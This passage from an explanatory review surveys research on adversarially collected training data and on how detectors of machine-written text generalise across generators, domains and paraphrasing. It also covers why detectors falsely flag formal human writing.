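Some benefits carried over to separate tests. Adding ANLI to RoBERTa's training data raised its accuracy on a test of numerical reasoning from 62% to 81%, probably because many ANLI examples involve numbers. Its scores on tests involving spelling errors and word overlap hardly changed. Nie and colleagues also found that replacing part of the standard training data with ANLI examples did not reduce accuracy on SNLI or MNLI.

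The best test of carry-over to new sources comes from *On the Efficacy of Adversarial Data Collection for Question Answering* (2021). Kaushik, Kiela and colleagues randomly assigned crowd workers to write either ordinary questions or questions meant to fool a model, all based on the same pool of passages. They then trained models on equal numbers of questions from each group.

Models trained on the adversarial questions usually did better on adversarial test sets from earlier research. One RoBERTa model scored 6 to 9 points higher than a model trained on ordinary questions. But on twelve datasets from other sources, the adversarially trained models usually did worse. Adding the adversarial questions to an existing training set, instead of using them alone, produced a similar pattern.

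Part of the drop in accuracy on ordinary questions may come from training only on questions that fooled a model. Kaushik and colleagues also trained RoBERTa on a random selection of the questions written to fool BERT, whether or not they had succeeded. Training only on the successful questions instead raised the share of exactly correct answers on similar questions from 48.0% to 49.2%, but lowered it on ordinary questions from 72.5% to 67.9%. Questions that fool one model are an unusual sample, so training on them can itself introduce a distribution shift.

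### Where do current models stand?

Little is firmly established about how the strongest models of 2026 perform on these four tests. The three language models in Yang and colleagues' study scored between 18% and 34% on adversarially altered inference examples, but those models are now several generations old.

Altered text can still greatly reduce accuracy in at least some systems. In *Hybrid Adversarial Defence for Natural Language Understanding Tasks* (2026), a model without a defence classified 24.5% of claims correctly when an automated attack altered the inputs, while one defended version reached 58.1%. These results come from fine-tuned models, so they are a poor guide to the strongest general-purpose systems.

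High scores on the old test sets would not answer the question either, because a new model may have seen them in training. The examples were also ones that fooled earlier models, and a newer model may have different weaknesses. Finding those would require running a new search against the new model or having people try to fool it.

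## What does a fine-tuned detector of machine-written text learn?

A detector has to predict a text's origin, and the words are only indirect evidence of it. No word makes a text machine-written in the way that "great" makes a review positive. A person and a language model can produce the same sentence, and the correct label then depends on which of them wrote it. A detector therefore has to rely on differences between how the people and the generators in its training data happened to write.

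Those differences can shift when the human text comes from new authors or has a different subject or register (how formal the writing is), or when the machine text comes from a new generator or was produced with a different prompt or settings.

*Measuring, Localizing, and Reducing the AI-Like Writing Style of Post-Trained LLMs* (Anand, Singh and colleagues, 2026) shows how much machine-written text can vary. The study compared base models, which have only been pretrained, with versions trained further to act as assistants. Both continued the same human-written openings at similar lengths. Pangram, a commercial detector, flagged 98.5% of the assistants' texts and 9.2% of the base models' texts. GPTZero, another commercial detector, flagged 84.5% and 2.9%, respectively. Machines wrote all of these continuations, so the detectors evidently respond to the style of assistants more than to machine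 origin.

Base-model text can still be detected. *Diversity Boosts AI-Generated Text Detection* (2025) reports 97.33% accuracy on text from one base model, using a detector that measures how much the predictability of words varies within a text.

The prompt used to generate a text can even reverse a cue. *Represented but misread* (2026) asked language models, rather than fine-tuned detectors, to judge who had written group-chat messages. Most of the assistant models treated long words and a formal, noun-heavy style as signs of a machine. But the machine messages came from current models imitating a private chat, and they used a more varied vocabulary than the students' real messages.

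### A direction that exists before fine-tuning

Smirnov (2026) proposes in *Amplifying, Not Learning* that a fine-tuned detector mostly amplifies a distinction its pretrained encoder already makes between more and less typical text. Typicality here means how predictable a text is to a language model.

The argument starts with an encoder that nobody has fine-tuned. Smirnov averages the feature vectors of a set of machine texts and those of a set of human texts, then takes the difference and scales it to length 1:

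d = (μ_machine − μ_human) / ‖μ_machine − μ_human‖

The class axis is the direction d from the average feature vector of the human texts to that of the machine texts, scaled to length 1. The human texts come from HC3, a dataset of answers to questions by people and by ChatGPT. The dot product of d with a text's feature vector shows how far the text lies toward the machine side. For example, suppose there are two features, and the averages are (3, 4) for machine texts and (0, 0) for human texts. Then d = (0.6, 0.8), and a text with features (2, 1) scores 2.

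Smirnov finds a second direction, the typicality axis, from human texts alone. The features change in this direction as human texts become more predictable to a separate language model. The cosine between the two axes is about 0.79, where 1 means they are identical. Predictable human writing therefore tends to lie toward the machine side before any detector training.

To see how much fine-tuning adds, Smirnov compared a linear probe on the untuned encoder with a fully fine-tuned detector. On generators absent from the training data, the probe had an AUROC of 0.752 and the detector 0.831. Chance is 0.5, so the probe achieved 76% of the detector's improvement over chance. Fine-tuning helped, but most of the ability to recognise new generators was already present in the untuned encoder's features.

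Two other studies support this part of the account. In *Linear Probing Provides Robust and Efficient Detection of Machine-Generated Text*, Quaremba, Yan and colleagues (2026) found that, inside an untuned Llama model, a flat boundary largely separates human from machine text from about the sixth layer onward. Probes trained on different datasets had similar directions, although the similarity between benchmarks was only moderate. Quaremba and colleagues don't claim a single universal direction exists.

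Blicharz and Grunwald (2026), in *A Mechanistic Study of AI-Text Detection Neurons in Frozen BERT*, trained probes on an untuned BERT and tested them on generator families the probes had never seen. Accuracy was between 88.6% and 99.7%, but the features that mattered differed between generators. For each of six generators, they identified the 45 to 62 features, out of 9,216, that their method selected most consistently. The sets for base models and assistant models hardly overlapped, and only 17 features appeared in the sets of at least three generators. This suggests a small shared signal alongside generator-specific ones. The selected features also had no consistent link to simple text statistics, so they don't amount to a single cue in the wording.

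### What carries over to a new generator

Smirnov next splits the fine-tuned detector into an inherited part, which the untuned encoder's axis already accounts for, and a residual, which fine-tuning added. On new generators, the inherited part had an AUROC of about 0.72 to 0.86, depending on the test, while the residual reached only 0.55 to 0.60. The complete detector scored 0.844 in the same comparison.

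A second test shows that the residual has some use on familiar text. Smirnov matched human and machine texts so that both groups were equally typical, as measured by the encoder's own features. If the detector relied on typicality, it should struggle to tell the two groups apart.

| Texts compared | AUROC |
|---|---|
| New generators, no matching | 0.85 |
| New generators, matched on perplexity under a separate language model | 0.83 |
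| New generators, matched on the encoder's internal typicality | 0.58 |
| Familiar source (*New York Times* articles), matched on internal typicality | 0.99 |

The detector must have learned other cues, because it still separates the matched texts almost perfectly when the source is familiar. Those cues help little with a new generator. This resembles shortcut learning, except that the simple, pre-existing cue is the one that generalises.

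The second and third rows are harder to reconcile. If predictability were what carries over, matching the texts on perplexity should have hurt detection too, but AUROC hardly changed. Smirnov's explanation is that perplexity under another model is a poor substitute for the encoder's internal measure of typicality. That may be right, but it makes the claim difficult to check, because this measure is then only a position along a direction in one encoder, and matching texts on that position also equalises anything else that varies along the same direction.

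Smirnov repeated parts of the study with Chinese text and Python code. The inherited part again transferred much better than the residual (0.825 against 0.648 for Chinese), but the collapse after matching did not recur. For both Chinese and Python, several cues distinguished the new generator's text from human text.

### The missing half of the likelihood ratio

Why would a detector of typicality flag careful human writing? The best possible test compares how probable a text is under each of the two explanations:

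Λ(x) = p(x|AI) / p(x|human)

For any chosen false-positive rate, a detector catches the largest share of machine texts by flagging those with the highest ratio of the probability that a machine would write the text to the probability that a human would. A score that measures only how predictable a text is to a language model approximates the first probability and leaves out the second.

Suppose that a student's polished paragraph has a probability of 8, in some very small unit, under both machine writing and human writing. The ratio of machine to human probability is 1, so the words are no evidence either way. An oddly phrased machine paragraph has a probability of 2 under machine writing and 0.5 under human writing, so its ratio is 4. The ratio correctly ranks the machine paragraph as more suspicious. The probability under machine writing alone would rank the student's paragraph higher,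 because it doesn't account for how common fluent prose is among skilled human writers.

Smirnov tested this explanation on zero-shot scores by gradually restoring the denominator. Smirnov measured bias as the AUROC for ranking formal human essays as more machine-like than informal human texts, where 0.5 means no bias. It fell from 0.78 with the numerator alone to 0.51 with the denominator fully restored. Existing detectors fit the pattern. A score based on each word's rank had an AUROC of 0.907, while Binoculars, which compares two measures of predictability, had 0.454. According to Smirnov, however, restoring the denominator also makes new generators harder to detect.

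Unlike these scores, a fine-tuned detector sees human texts during training and can learn a denominator from them. But it learns how probable a text is among those particular human texts. If they are mostly casual answers to questions, a formal essay is improbable among them, and the detector will overestimate the ratio. This ordinary shift in the human class would produce the same false accusations even if the detector did not use predictability.

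Smirnov has some evidence against that alternative. The detector flagged 72% of scripted dialogue, which is not very formal but is highly predictable, and which it had not seen in training. But a simple classifier that used only short sequences of characters, with no measure of predictability, flagged 90% of *New York Times* articles at its own threshold. A detector can evidently flag formal writing for reasons other than predictability.

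### What happens when the text changes

Comparisons between existing texts can show only correlation, so Smirnov also changed the texts and measured the effect on the score.

One experiment raised the generator's temperature setting, which makes it choose less probable words more often. As in temperature scaling, raising the temperature from 1 to 2 changes the probabilities of two candidate words from 0.9 and 0.1 to 0.75 and 0.25. The detector's average score for machine text fell from 0.92 at low temperature to 0.07 at high temperature. Of 100 machine texts that it had caught, it classified 86 as human after the change.

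High temperature can also make writing less formal, so Smirnov varied temperature and formality separately in 102 texts of matched length. Typicality had a larger effect than formality on all three detectors, by factors of 2.6, 8.6 and 3.4.

The other experiment edited human texts. Minimal grammar corrections raised the detector's score by 0.15 to 0.21 on essays by non-native writers of English, about three times as much as on fluent native writing. Edits to *New York Times* articles, which had few errors to correct, had almost no effect, so editing alone does not explain the rise.

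These experiments show that changing how a text is written can change the detector's verdict even when the text's origin stays the same. They are weaker evidence that predictability is the cause, because a higher temperature also brings in rarer words and looser connections between sentences, and correcting grammar changes more than one property of a text. The relation between predictability and the verdict also does not hold at the extremes, where the detector again flagged text that was very heavily corrupted or generated at very high temperature.

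### Formal essays and high-temperature text

A detector built on ELECTRA rated formal essays by native English writers as much more likely to be machine-written than machine texts generated at high temperature. The median score was 0.995 for the 600 essays and 0.105 for the 90 machine texts.

This does not mean that the detector usually ranks human essays above machine text. The machine texts in this comparison are the kind most likely to escape it, and ordinary low-temperature text scores much higher. How many essays it flags also depends heavily on the threshold:

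| How the threshold was set | Share of formal essays flagged |
|---|---|
| Default | 70% |
| To flag 1% of the reference human texts | 40% |
| To catch 90% of machine texts from a familiar domain | 5.5% |

In the second row, the false-positive rate chosen on the reference texts does not hold for formal essays. In the third, a stricter threshold avoids flagging most of the essays and catches most familiar machine text, so the scores still contain useful information.

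That threshold works less well for unfamiliar generators, whose texts tend to get lower scores. To catch 90% of machine text from new generators, the ELECTRA detector had to flag 69% of formal human writing from other sources. Smirnov describes this as a trade-off of generalisation, because the same axis that helps with new generators also puts formal writers on the machine side. None of the debiasing methods in the study removed the problem without making something else worse.

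Chatgpt-detector-roberta, a public detector that Smirnov did not train, shows the same bias. It flagged 56% of formal essays at a nominal false-positive rate of 1%. With text length held constant, four of six detectors flagged formal writing disproportionately. One of the other two did not, so a fine-tuned detector doesn't have to have this bias.

### Does the axis cause the transfer?

The most direct test of the mechanism is to delete the axis from a finished detector and see whether it still recognises new generators. Smirnov did this with LEACE, which removes all linear trace of a chosen direction from the features, and detection of new generators held up. Partial removal by another method changed the AUROC by at most 0.005. If the axis were the only thing that carried over to new generators, removing it should have seriously damaged detection.

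Smirnov replies that the detector performs worse when a training penalty discourages it from using typicality. With the penalty, the ELECTRA detector's AUROC on new generators fell from 0.94 to 0.36, while its in-distribution AUROC fell only from 0.999 to 0.995. But a training penalty can change many features at once, so this intervention isolates the axis less cleanly than deletion does.

Two further results are hard to reconcile with this account. First, Smirnov reports that the typicality axis is nearly at right angles to a linear approximation of the detector's decision, with a cosine of 0.103, although another analysis in the paper puts its alignment with the decision at about 0.79. Second, at least 87% of texts from 2025 commercial generators were more predictable to a language model than the median piece of professional journalism. Yet in three untuned encoders, the class axis separated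 these texts from *New York Times* articles with an AUROC of only 0.25 to 0.50, so it often placed the articles further toward the machine side. Predictability and the encoder's axis therefore give different rankings of how typical the texts are.

So far, only one author has reported the full mechanism. Independent groups using different models have found that encoders separate human from machine text even before fine-tuning, so the evidence for that part is fairly strong. There is much weaker evidence that the separating direction is typicality, and that it alone explains both the transfer and the false accusations.

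Blicharz and Grunwald's experiments suggest that deletion may do so little partly because the remaining features carry enough of the same information. When they replaced the selected features of human texts with those of machine texts, the probe's classification changed to "machine" for 1% to 8% of the texts, at least ten times as often as when they replaced random features. But setting the same features to their average values lowered accuracy by no more than about 0.1 points for five of the six generators. They tested a probe on an untuned encoder, so a fine-tuned detector might behave differently.

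### Neurons that respond to the topic

Some of what a detector learns from fine-tuning is about the topics of its training texts. Borile and Abrate (2025), in *How to Generalize the Detection of AI-Generated Text*, looked for this knowledge in a BERT detector they had fine-tuned on student essays about two topics, car-free cities and distance learning. They call a unit of the network a confounding neuron if it encodes a property of the dataset, such as the topic, instead of evidence about who wrote the text.

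To find these neurons, they listed the words most characteristic of each topic. They then scored how strongly each of the 36,864 neurons in BERT's intermediate layers was involved in processing those words, and kept the neurons that scored high in both human and machine texts. A neuron that responds to a topic in both kinds of text is unlikely to indicate whether a human or a machine wrote the text. Finally, they set the selected neurons to zero without retraining the detector.

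Switching off about 20 neurons raised accuracy on essays about other topics and on four datasets from other sources, by up to 6.9 percentage points. Switching off randomly chosen neurons had little effect. The confounding neurons were mostly in the early layers, while the neurons most relevant to the classification were almost all in the last layers.

Switching these units off is an intervention, so the result is good evidence that they were hurting the detector on unfamiliar text, but it doesn't show how. Borile and Abrate report accuracy, which can rise just because the scores are better placed relative to the threshold. They also got similar gains when they chose units a different way and switched off about 30% of all units, so the problem may not lie in a few special neurons.

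The method can also make the detector worse. When an algorithm grouped the essays into topics, some groups contained almost only human or only machine texts. Switching off the neurons linked to those groups lowered accuracy by up to 5.2 points, because those neurons carried evidence about the label as well as the topic. The search also starts from topic words, so it can miss stylistic confounders, such as the register of the human texts.

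Other analyses have found equally narrow cues, which is consistent with Smirnov's residual. *Building Auditable AI Text Detectors with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) reports that detectors often use very specific sequences of tokens and formatting. *Why AI-Generated Text Detection Fails* (2026) concludes that its detector learned features of the machine-written texts in its training data rather than features of machine-written text in general.

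### Which features of the writing carry over?

Smirnov's account predicts that a few general properties will transfer between generators but most others will not. El Attar, Dönmez and colleagues (2026) provide a useful comparison in *A Systematic Analysis of Linguistic Features in AI-Generated English Text Detection*, because their classifier uses only measurable properties of the text. They computed 284 features, such as the frequency of each part of speech, for texts from 30 models and 10 domains. Three measure lexical richness, the variety of a text's vocabulary. The table gives macro F1, the average of the F1 scores for the human and machine classes.

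| Features used | Familiar models and domains | New models and domains |
|---|---|---|
| All 284 | 83.2 | 81.1 |
| All except lexical richness | 68.9 | 57.5 |
| Lexical richness only | 78.0 | 89.4 |

On unfamiliar text, three features did better than the full set of 284. The others improved results on familiar text but worsened them on unfamiliar text, much like Smirnov's residual. Lexical richness may also be related to typicality, since a text that reuses the same words is easier to predict, but El Attar and colleagues did not test this. Their generators all continued human-written openings, and the group-chat messages suggest that a different prompt can change even this signal.

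The study shows which differences exist in the texts, but a neural detector may use others. In *Explaining Generalization of AI-Generated Text Detectors Through Linguistic Analysis*, Xia, Stańczak and Roth (2026) came closer to testing which differences detectors use. They fine-tuned 168 detectors on each of two encoders, one for every combination of seven generators, six prompting methods and four datasets, then checked whether accuracy on new text was related to changes in 80 linguistic features.

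No feature explained the results in general. For detectors built on DeBERTa, accuracy on new generators was most closely related to changes in the use of the past tense (correlation 0.42). For those built on a multilingual RoBERTa, the closest relation was with the frequency of the word "it" (0.39). Detectors trained on the same texts may therefore rely on different cues. When the dataset changed, no correlation remained significant after correction for the number of features tested. Xia and colleagues stress that their analysis cannot establish causes, which would require changing one feature at a time and measuring the detector's response.

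## How well do detectors work on models and subjects they were not trained on?

In 2019, OpenAI released an early detector, a RoBERTa classifier fine-tuned on the output of its text generator GPT-2. Researchers still use it as a baseline, although it can miss nearly all text from newer models. *Large Language Model Turnover Undermines Screening for Artificial Intelligence-Assisted Scientific Writing* (2026) tested it on scientific text rewritten by 23 newer language model versions. At a false-positive rate (FPR) of 1%, it caught a median of 0.1% of the rewrites. OpenAI released another classifier in January 2023 and withdrew it that July, citing its low accuracy.

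Detectors trained on more recent text can also fail when the subject or the generator changes. The drop in performance varies widely, and it depends on whether one measures how well a detector ranks texts or how well it classifies them.

### A plain detector on familiar text

Shen and colleagues fine-tuned RoBERTa separately on four benchmarks, which are collections of human and machine texts for testing detectors.

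| Benchmark | Kinds of text | Generators |
|---|---|---|
| IntelLabs | Peer reviews of research papers | 5 models |
| MAGE | Ten domains, including news, stories and opinion posts | 27 models |
| FAID | Student theses and paper abstracts | 4 model families |
| MIRAGE | Five mixed domains | 17 models |

On text like its training data, the plain RoBERTa classifier did about as well as more elaborate detectors, or better. It detected all the peer reviews written by GPT-4o at an FPR of 0.1%, while Anchor, a detector designed for that benchmark, detected 63.5%. This comparison somewhat favors RoBERTa, because Anchor learns only a threshold from the training reviews. On MAGE, RoBERTa had an AUROC of 0.982, compared with 0.990 for Longformer, which can process eight times as much of each text.

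Shen and colleagues argue that earlier papers overstated their progress by comparing new detectors with OpenAI's 2019 detector without retraining it on the new data. Much of the apparent improvement came from training on suitable text.

### Moving between benchmarks

They then tested each RoBERTa detector on the benchmarks it had not seen. The table shows some of the results, given as the true-positive rate (TPR) at an FPR of 1%.

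| Trained on | Tested on | AUROC | TPR at 1% FPR |
|---|---|---|---|
| IntelLabs | IntelLabs | 1.000 | 99.9% |
| IntelLabs | MAGE | 0.533 | 3.4% |
| MAGE | MAGE | 0.982 | 80.1% |
| MAGE | IntelLabs | 0.931 | 52.9% |
| MIRAGE | MIRAGE | 0.976 | 78.4% |
| MIRAGE | IntelLabs | 0.995 | 89.1% |
| MIRAGE | FAID | 0.920 | 4.2% |

The detector trained on peer reviews ranks peer reviews perfectly but is close to chance on MAGE. The MAGE detector ranks peer reviews fairly well, and the MIRAGE detector ranks them even better, although it was trained on only 1,000 texts. Machine-written reviews seem easy to recognise, which may make them poor training data, because a detector can identify them using a narrow shortcut.

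These figures combine the effects of changes in subject, generator and the meaning of the label. MIRAGE labels human text as machine-written if a model has polished it, so some of the loss may be concept shift, which no detector could avoid. Each figure also comes from a single training run, so small differences between them mean little.

Training on several benchmarks at once did not solve the problem. Shen and colleagues trained detectors on three benchmarks at a time and tested them on the fourth. On FAID, their AUROC was between 0.76 and 0.83, while the detector trained on MIRAGE alone scored 0.920. On MAGE, their AUROC never exceeded 0.61. OpenAI's 2019 detector scored 0.725 on MAGE, higher than any of the new detectors trained on other benchmarks, probably because MAGE includes text from models of the GPT-2 era.

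### How can a good ranking catch so little?

On FAID, the MIRAGE detector has an AUROC of 0.92 but catches only 4.2% of the machine texts at an FPR of 1%. This can happen when a few human texts score higher than the machine texts. Suppose there are 100 human and 100 machine texts, and eight of the human texts score higher than every machine text while the other 92 score lower. Each machine text then outranks 92 of the 100 human texts, so the AUROC is 0.92. To flag no more than one human text, the threshold has to be above seven of the eight high-scoring ones. That is also above every machine text, so the detector catches none of them.

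AUROC averages over the whole ranking, while the TPR at a low FPR depends on the few human texts that look most like machine writing. The MAGE detector has a similar AUROC on peer reviews (0.931) but catches 52.9% of the machine-written ones, presumably because fewer human reviews get extreme scores.

### Holding out one subject

In a milder test that changed only the subject, Shen and colleagues trained RoBERTa on nine of MAGE's ten domains and tested it on the tenth, keeping the same pool of generators. Averaged over the ten choices of test domain, AUROC was 0.934 and the TPR at 1% FPR was 58.8%. The TPR ranged from 86.6% on posts from an opinion forum to 27.4% on a set of news articles.

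Even these figures depend on setting the threshold with labelled texts from the new domain. The detector's own scores were much less usable, because it gave 60.4% of the 5,000 human texts from held-out domains a probability of at least 0.95 of being machine-written. AUROC could stay high because most machine texts scored even higher.

The detector gave 99.4% of the 10,000 texts a probability of being machine-written below 0.05 or above 0.95, and it was wrong about 31% of those, or roughly 3,080 texts. Almost all of these confident errors were human texts, 3,019 of which it scored as almost certainly machine-written. Adapting the detector with a few labelled texts from the new domain recovered part of the lost true positive rate.

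The results for single domains are less precise than they look. David (2026), in *On the Generalizability of AI-Generated Text Detection*, warns that many tests at a low FPR use too few texts to be statistically reliable. Each MAGE domain in this experiment has 500 human test texts, so an FPR of 1% allows only five false positives, and a few unusual texts can change the threshold substantially. The average over ten domains and the 60.4% figure, which does not depend on a threshold chosen from the test data, are steadier.

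### Why does transfer to HC3 work?

Detectors do not always do worse on another benchmark. When Shen and colleagues tested their MAGE detector on HC3, a collection of answers by people and ChatGPT, it had an average AUROC of 0.988 and a TPR of 89.6% at 1% FPR, compared with a TPR of 80.1% on MAGE itself. Even in medicine, the hardest of the five subjects, it caught 82.0% of the machine answers.

HC3 probably differs less from MAGE than the separate names suggest. Both include answers from the Reddit forum ELI5 ("explain like I'm five") and text from OpenAI models. HC3's ChatGPT answers also seem easy to recognise, since even simple measures of predictability separate them well from the human ones. A good result on HC3 is therefore weak evidence that a detector will work elsewhere.

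### New subject or new generator?

FAID has separate test sets for new subjects and new generators, which makes it possible to compare their effects. The task is to label a text as human, machine or mixed. A new subject reduced the accuracy of Shen and colleagues' RoBERTa classifier much more than new generators did. The classifier was right 93.7% of the time on familiar academic text, and 92.7% when the academic text came from three new generators. On essays for the IELTS English test by familiar generators, accuracy fell 21 points to 72.7%. It was 67.7% when the essays came from new generators.

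In *C-ReD*, Qing, Wu and colleagues (2026) found a similar pattern in Chinese. Their benchmark covers film reviews, school essays, answers to questions, news and academic writing, with machine versions from nine models. To isolate the effect of the subject, they retrained the smaller version of OpenAI's 2019 detector on one domain at a time, using GPT-4o as the only generator in both training and testing. The average AUROC was 0.985 on the training domain and 0.864 on the other four.

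The test on new generators used a detector trained on all five domains with text from seven models. Its average AUROC was 0.963 on those seven models. On two models absent from the training data, it was 0.984 (Claude 3.5 Haiku) and 0.932 (Gemini 2.5 Flash). A detector trained on seven generators apparently also works on an eighth. The test on new domains was more severe, however, because it trained on a single domain, whereas this one trained on seven generators.

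Detectors can also transfer better between two subjects in one direction than in the other. With GPT-4o as the generator, a detector trained on film reviews had an AUROC of 0.583 on news, but one trained on news reached 0.984 on film reviews. *C-HAT-Bench* (2026), another Chinese benchmark, reports a similar asymmetry. Literature was the hardest subject to transfer to, with an average accuracy of 78.2%, but detectors trained on literature averaged 85.4% on other subjects.

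These two benchmarks differ on which subject is best to train on. Qing and colleagues found that training on answers to questions often transferred well. In *C-HAT-Bench*, a detector trained on such answers averaged 79.9% on other domains and only 61.8% on legal text, while one trained on news averaged 87.5%.

### When the generator matters as much

New generators caused a larger drop in performance for the feature-based classifier that El Attar and colleagues built. They divided the 30 models in their extended version of MAGE into seven families and held out one family or one domain at a time. The table gives average accuracy and AUROC. In the first and third rows, each family or domain had its own classifier.

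| Test | Accuracy | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Familiar model family | 83.3% | 0.985 |
| New model family | 72.9% | 0.957 |
| Familiar domain | 90.6% | 0.986 |
| New domain | 80.9% | 0.964 |
| New family and new domain | 68.9% | 0.951 |

Accuracy fell by about ten points on text from a new model family, and by about the same amount on text from a new domain. AUROC hardly fell, so much of the loss came from a threshold that no longer suited the texts, as was also true for RoBERTa.

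Two differences may explain why generators mattered more here than in FAID or *C-ReD*. Leaving out a whole family is a larger change than adding one more chatbot, and several of MAGE's families consist of older models whose writing may differ more than that of current assistants. Results for individual families also varied widely around the averages, with macro F1 falling by 35 points for the models from EleutherAI, a research group, but rising by more than 5 for those from OpenAI.

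Which models produced the training text can matter more than how many did. El Attar and colleagues also trained a classifier on opinion posts by all 30 models, then tested it on posts for the same forum by newer GPT, Llama and Mistral models. It detected 25.8% of the machine posts. A classifier trained only on the OpenAI and Llama posts detected 90.2%, despite having less than half as much training text. The second classifier's test set left out the Mistral posts, so the comparison is not exact, but that alone is unlikely to explain such a large gap.

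### Five encoders on the same shift

How much performance a detector loses also depends on its pretrained encoder. In *Detecting the Machine*, Baidya, Baidya and Chawla (2026) fine-tuned five encoders on HC3 and tested them on a second dataset of answers written by people on Reddit's ELI5 forum and by Mistral-7B. They matched the human and machine answers by length so that a detector could not use length to tell them apart. The last column shows the average probability each detector gave that a human ELI5 answer was machine-written.

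| Encoder | AUROC on HC3 | AUROC on ELI5 | Accuracy on HC3 | Accuracy on ELI5 | Average score of human ELI5 answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | 0.995 | 0.949 | 90.4% | 84.0% | 0.23 |
| RoBERTa | 0.999 | 0.974 | 96.8% | 79.7% | 0.41 |
| ELECTRA | 0.997 | 0.960 | 86.4% | 84.9% | 0.28 |
| DistilBERT | 0.997 | 0.958 | 95.0% | 88.4% | 0.13 |
| DeBERTa | 0.991 | 0.876 | 88.9% | 57.3% | 0.85 |

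RoBERTa has the highest AUROC on the new texts, but at the default threshold it makes more errors than every other detector except DeBERTa. DistilBERT, the smallest of the five, makes the fewest, so a developer choosing by accuracy at that threshold would pick it over RoBERTa.

DeBERTa fails in the way Shen and colleagues describe. It gives almost every machine text a score near 1, but its scores for human answers also average 0.85.

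Baidya and colleagues conclude that a change of domain is the main obstacle. In a second stage, they had five new models answer HC3 and ELI5 questions. For all five models, RoBERTa had an AUROC of at least 0.976 on the HC3 questions, while DeBERTa scored only 0.50 to 0.61 on the ELI5 questions.

The evidence that a change of subject matters is weaker than it appears. More than two thirds of the question-and-answer pairs in HC3 come from the same Reddit forum as ELI5, so the two datasets largely share a subject. Differences in how researchers collected and cleaned the answers could matter more. A change of subject alone also can't explain why DeBERTa's AUROC on ELI5 was 0.876 when Mistral-7B wrote the machine answers but about 0.50 when either of two new models wrote them.

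Baidya and colleagues also tested whether generators whose text looks less like ChatGPT's are harder to detect. They measured the distance between the generators in DeBERTa's features and found no such relation. If anything, generators closer to ChatGPT were harder to detect. The two Qwen models, which were closest to ChatGPT by some of these measures, caused the largest drops in performance for several detectors. The result is tentative because it covers only five generators, but it fits the findings from BOSS.

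### Older and newer generators

New generators appear every few months, so developers need to know whether a detector trained on one generation works on the next. David compared RoBERTa and DeBERTa classifiers on text from several generations of OpenAI and Anthropic models. The classifiers kept a high TPR on the generation they were trained on, but how well they transferred between two generations depended on which one was used for training. David also found that some detectors had a high AUROC but a TPR near zero at a low FPR, as also happened in the transfer from MIRAGE to FAID.

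El Attar and colleagues tested one classifier on four new domains, with machine text from either GPT-4 or GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model from 2026. The overall AUROC was 0.923 for GPT-4 and 0.843 for the newer model. On news, it was above 0.99 for both, but on film reviews and medical text it fell from about 0.98 for GPT-4 to 0.87 for GPT-5.6 Sol. The study compared only two generators and used a classifier with simple features, so it does not show that detection gets steadily harder with newer generators.

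Benchmarks become outdated, just as detectors do. RAID, published in 2024, contains over 6 million texts from 11 language models across 8 domains. Its size makes it useful for comparing detectors, but a high score on it does not show how well a detector identifies text from models released since then.

A detector that works well on one new dataset may still fail on another. *Can We Trust LLM Detectors?* (2026) used RAID alongside CHEAT, a collection of academic abstracts, and M4, which covers several languages and generators. The detector it proposes generalised well to CHEAT, with few false positives, but had very low recall on M4, missing most of the machine text. All the other detectors in the study also did much worse on M4.

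### Paraphrased text

Paraphrasing can change a text's style while keeping its subject. MAGE includes a test set of human text from four new sources and machine text by GPT-4, plus a version of the set paraphrased by gpt-3.5-turbo. Paraphrasing reduced the AUROC of Shen and colleagues' RoBERTa detector from 0.969 to 0.782. Its average recall, the mean of the shares of human and machine texts classified correctly, fell from 76.0% to 68.6%. Longformer, which reads more of each text, did slightly worse than RoBERTa on the paraphrased texts.

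Part of this drop comes from how the benchmark labels paraphrased text, not from successful evasion. It counts every paraphrased text as machine-written, even if a person wrote the original. A detector that classifies such a text as human-written because it retains the author's style is therefore scored as wrong.

Baidya and colleagues had a small Qwen model rewrite machine answers to make them sound more human. Heavy rewriting lowered RoBERTa's AUROC on HC3 from 0.990 to 0.962 and DistilBERT's from 0.990 to 0.857. The share of machine answers that DistilBERT flagged fell from 99.5% to 67.5%. Light rewriting lowered DistilBERT's AUROC from 0.990 to 0.951 in one case, although Baidya and colleagues report that it never made detection harder. In most other cases it slightly raised AUROC, perhaps because the Qwen model added recognisable patterns of its own, and a more capable model might add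 fewer.

### Do zero-shot detectors avoid the problem?

A trained detector can outperform a zero-shot one even on a dataset it was not trained on, although the zero-shot detector has no labelled training set to overfit. In tests by Baidya and colleagues, a score based only on how predictable a text is to the smallest GPT-2 had an AUROC of 0.91 on both HC3 and ELI5. A RoBERTa detector trained on either dataset scored at least 0.966 on the other. *Can We Trust LLM Detectors?* also found that trained detectors did better on familiar text and that both kinds got worse under shift.

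Binoculars is one of the strongest zero-shot detectors. *VietBinoculars* (2025) explains that it divides a text's perplexity by its cross-perplexity, which measures how improbable one language model's predictions are under a closely related model. This corrects for text that is hard for any model to predict, such as an answer to an unusual prompt. When Binoculars was new, it had an F1 score above 99% in some tests and was presented as able to detect text from any language model at a false positive rate of 0.01% without retraining.

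David found that Binoculars fails on newer models. In *Large Language Model Turnover Undermines Screening for Artificial Intelligence-Assisted Scientific Writing*, it caught a median of 2.5% of scientific text rewritten by models, at a false positive rate of 1%. Fast-DetectGPT, a faster relative of DetectGPT, caught 4.3%. The two trained detectors in that comparison, which had learned from the older models GPT-2 and Vicuna, did worse, and none of the four would be useful for screening papers. Human text rewritten by a model is harder to detect than text a model has written from scratch, so these figures are not typical of all machine writing.

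*An Examination of AI-Generated Text Detectors Across Multiple Domains and Models* (Tufts, Zhao and Li, 2024) tested trained and zero-shot detectors on subjects and models that were new to them. In some settings, the true positive rate at a fixed false positive rate was as low as 0%.

A zero-shot detector still assumes something about machine text, usually that it is more predictable than human text. Qing and colleagues' results show that detection can fail when a generator breaks that assumption. On Chinese school essays, Fast-DetectGPT separated GPT-4o from human writers almost perfectly, with an AUROC above 0.999. For DeepSeek-R1, a model that reasons at length before it answers, the AUROC was 0.379. A score based only on the probability of the words had an AUROC of 0.233, so it usually ranked a human essay as more machine-like than a DeepSeek-R1 essay. One would expect this failure if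 these scores measure how typical a text is rather than whether a machine wrote it.

Reversing the score to suit DeepSeek-R1 would make it fail on GPT-4o, and a user does not know in advance which model wrote an essay. Part of the failure may come from GPT-J, the model that supplied the probabilities, which is old and was trained mainly on English. But the essays can still be told apart. Fine-tuning the smaller version of OpenAI's 2019 detector on *C-ReD*, which includes text from DeepSeek-R1, raised its AUROC on them from 0.552 to 0.890.

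## Which human writing is mistaken for machine writing?

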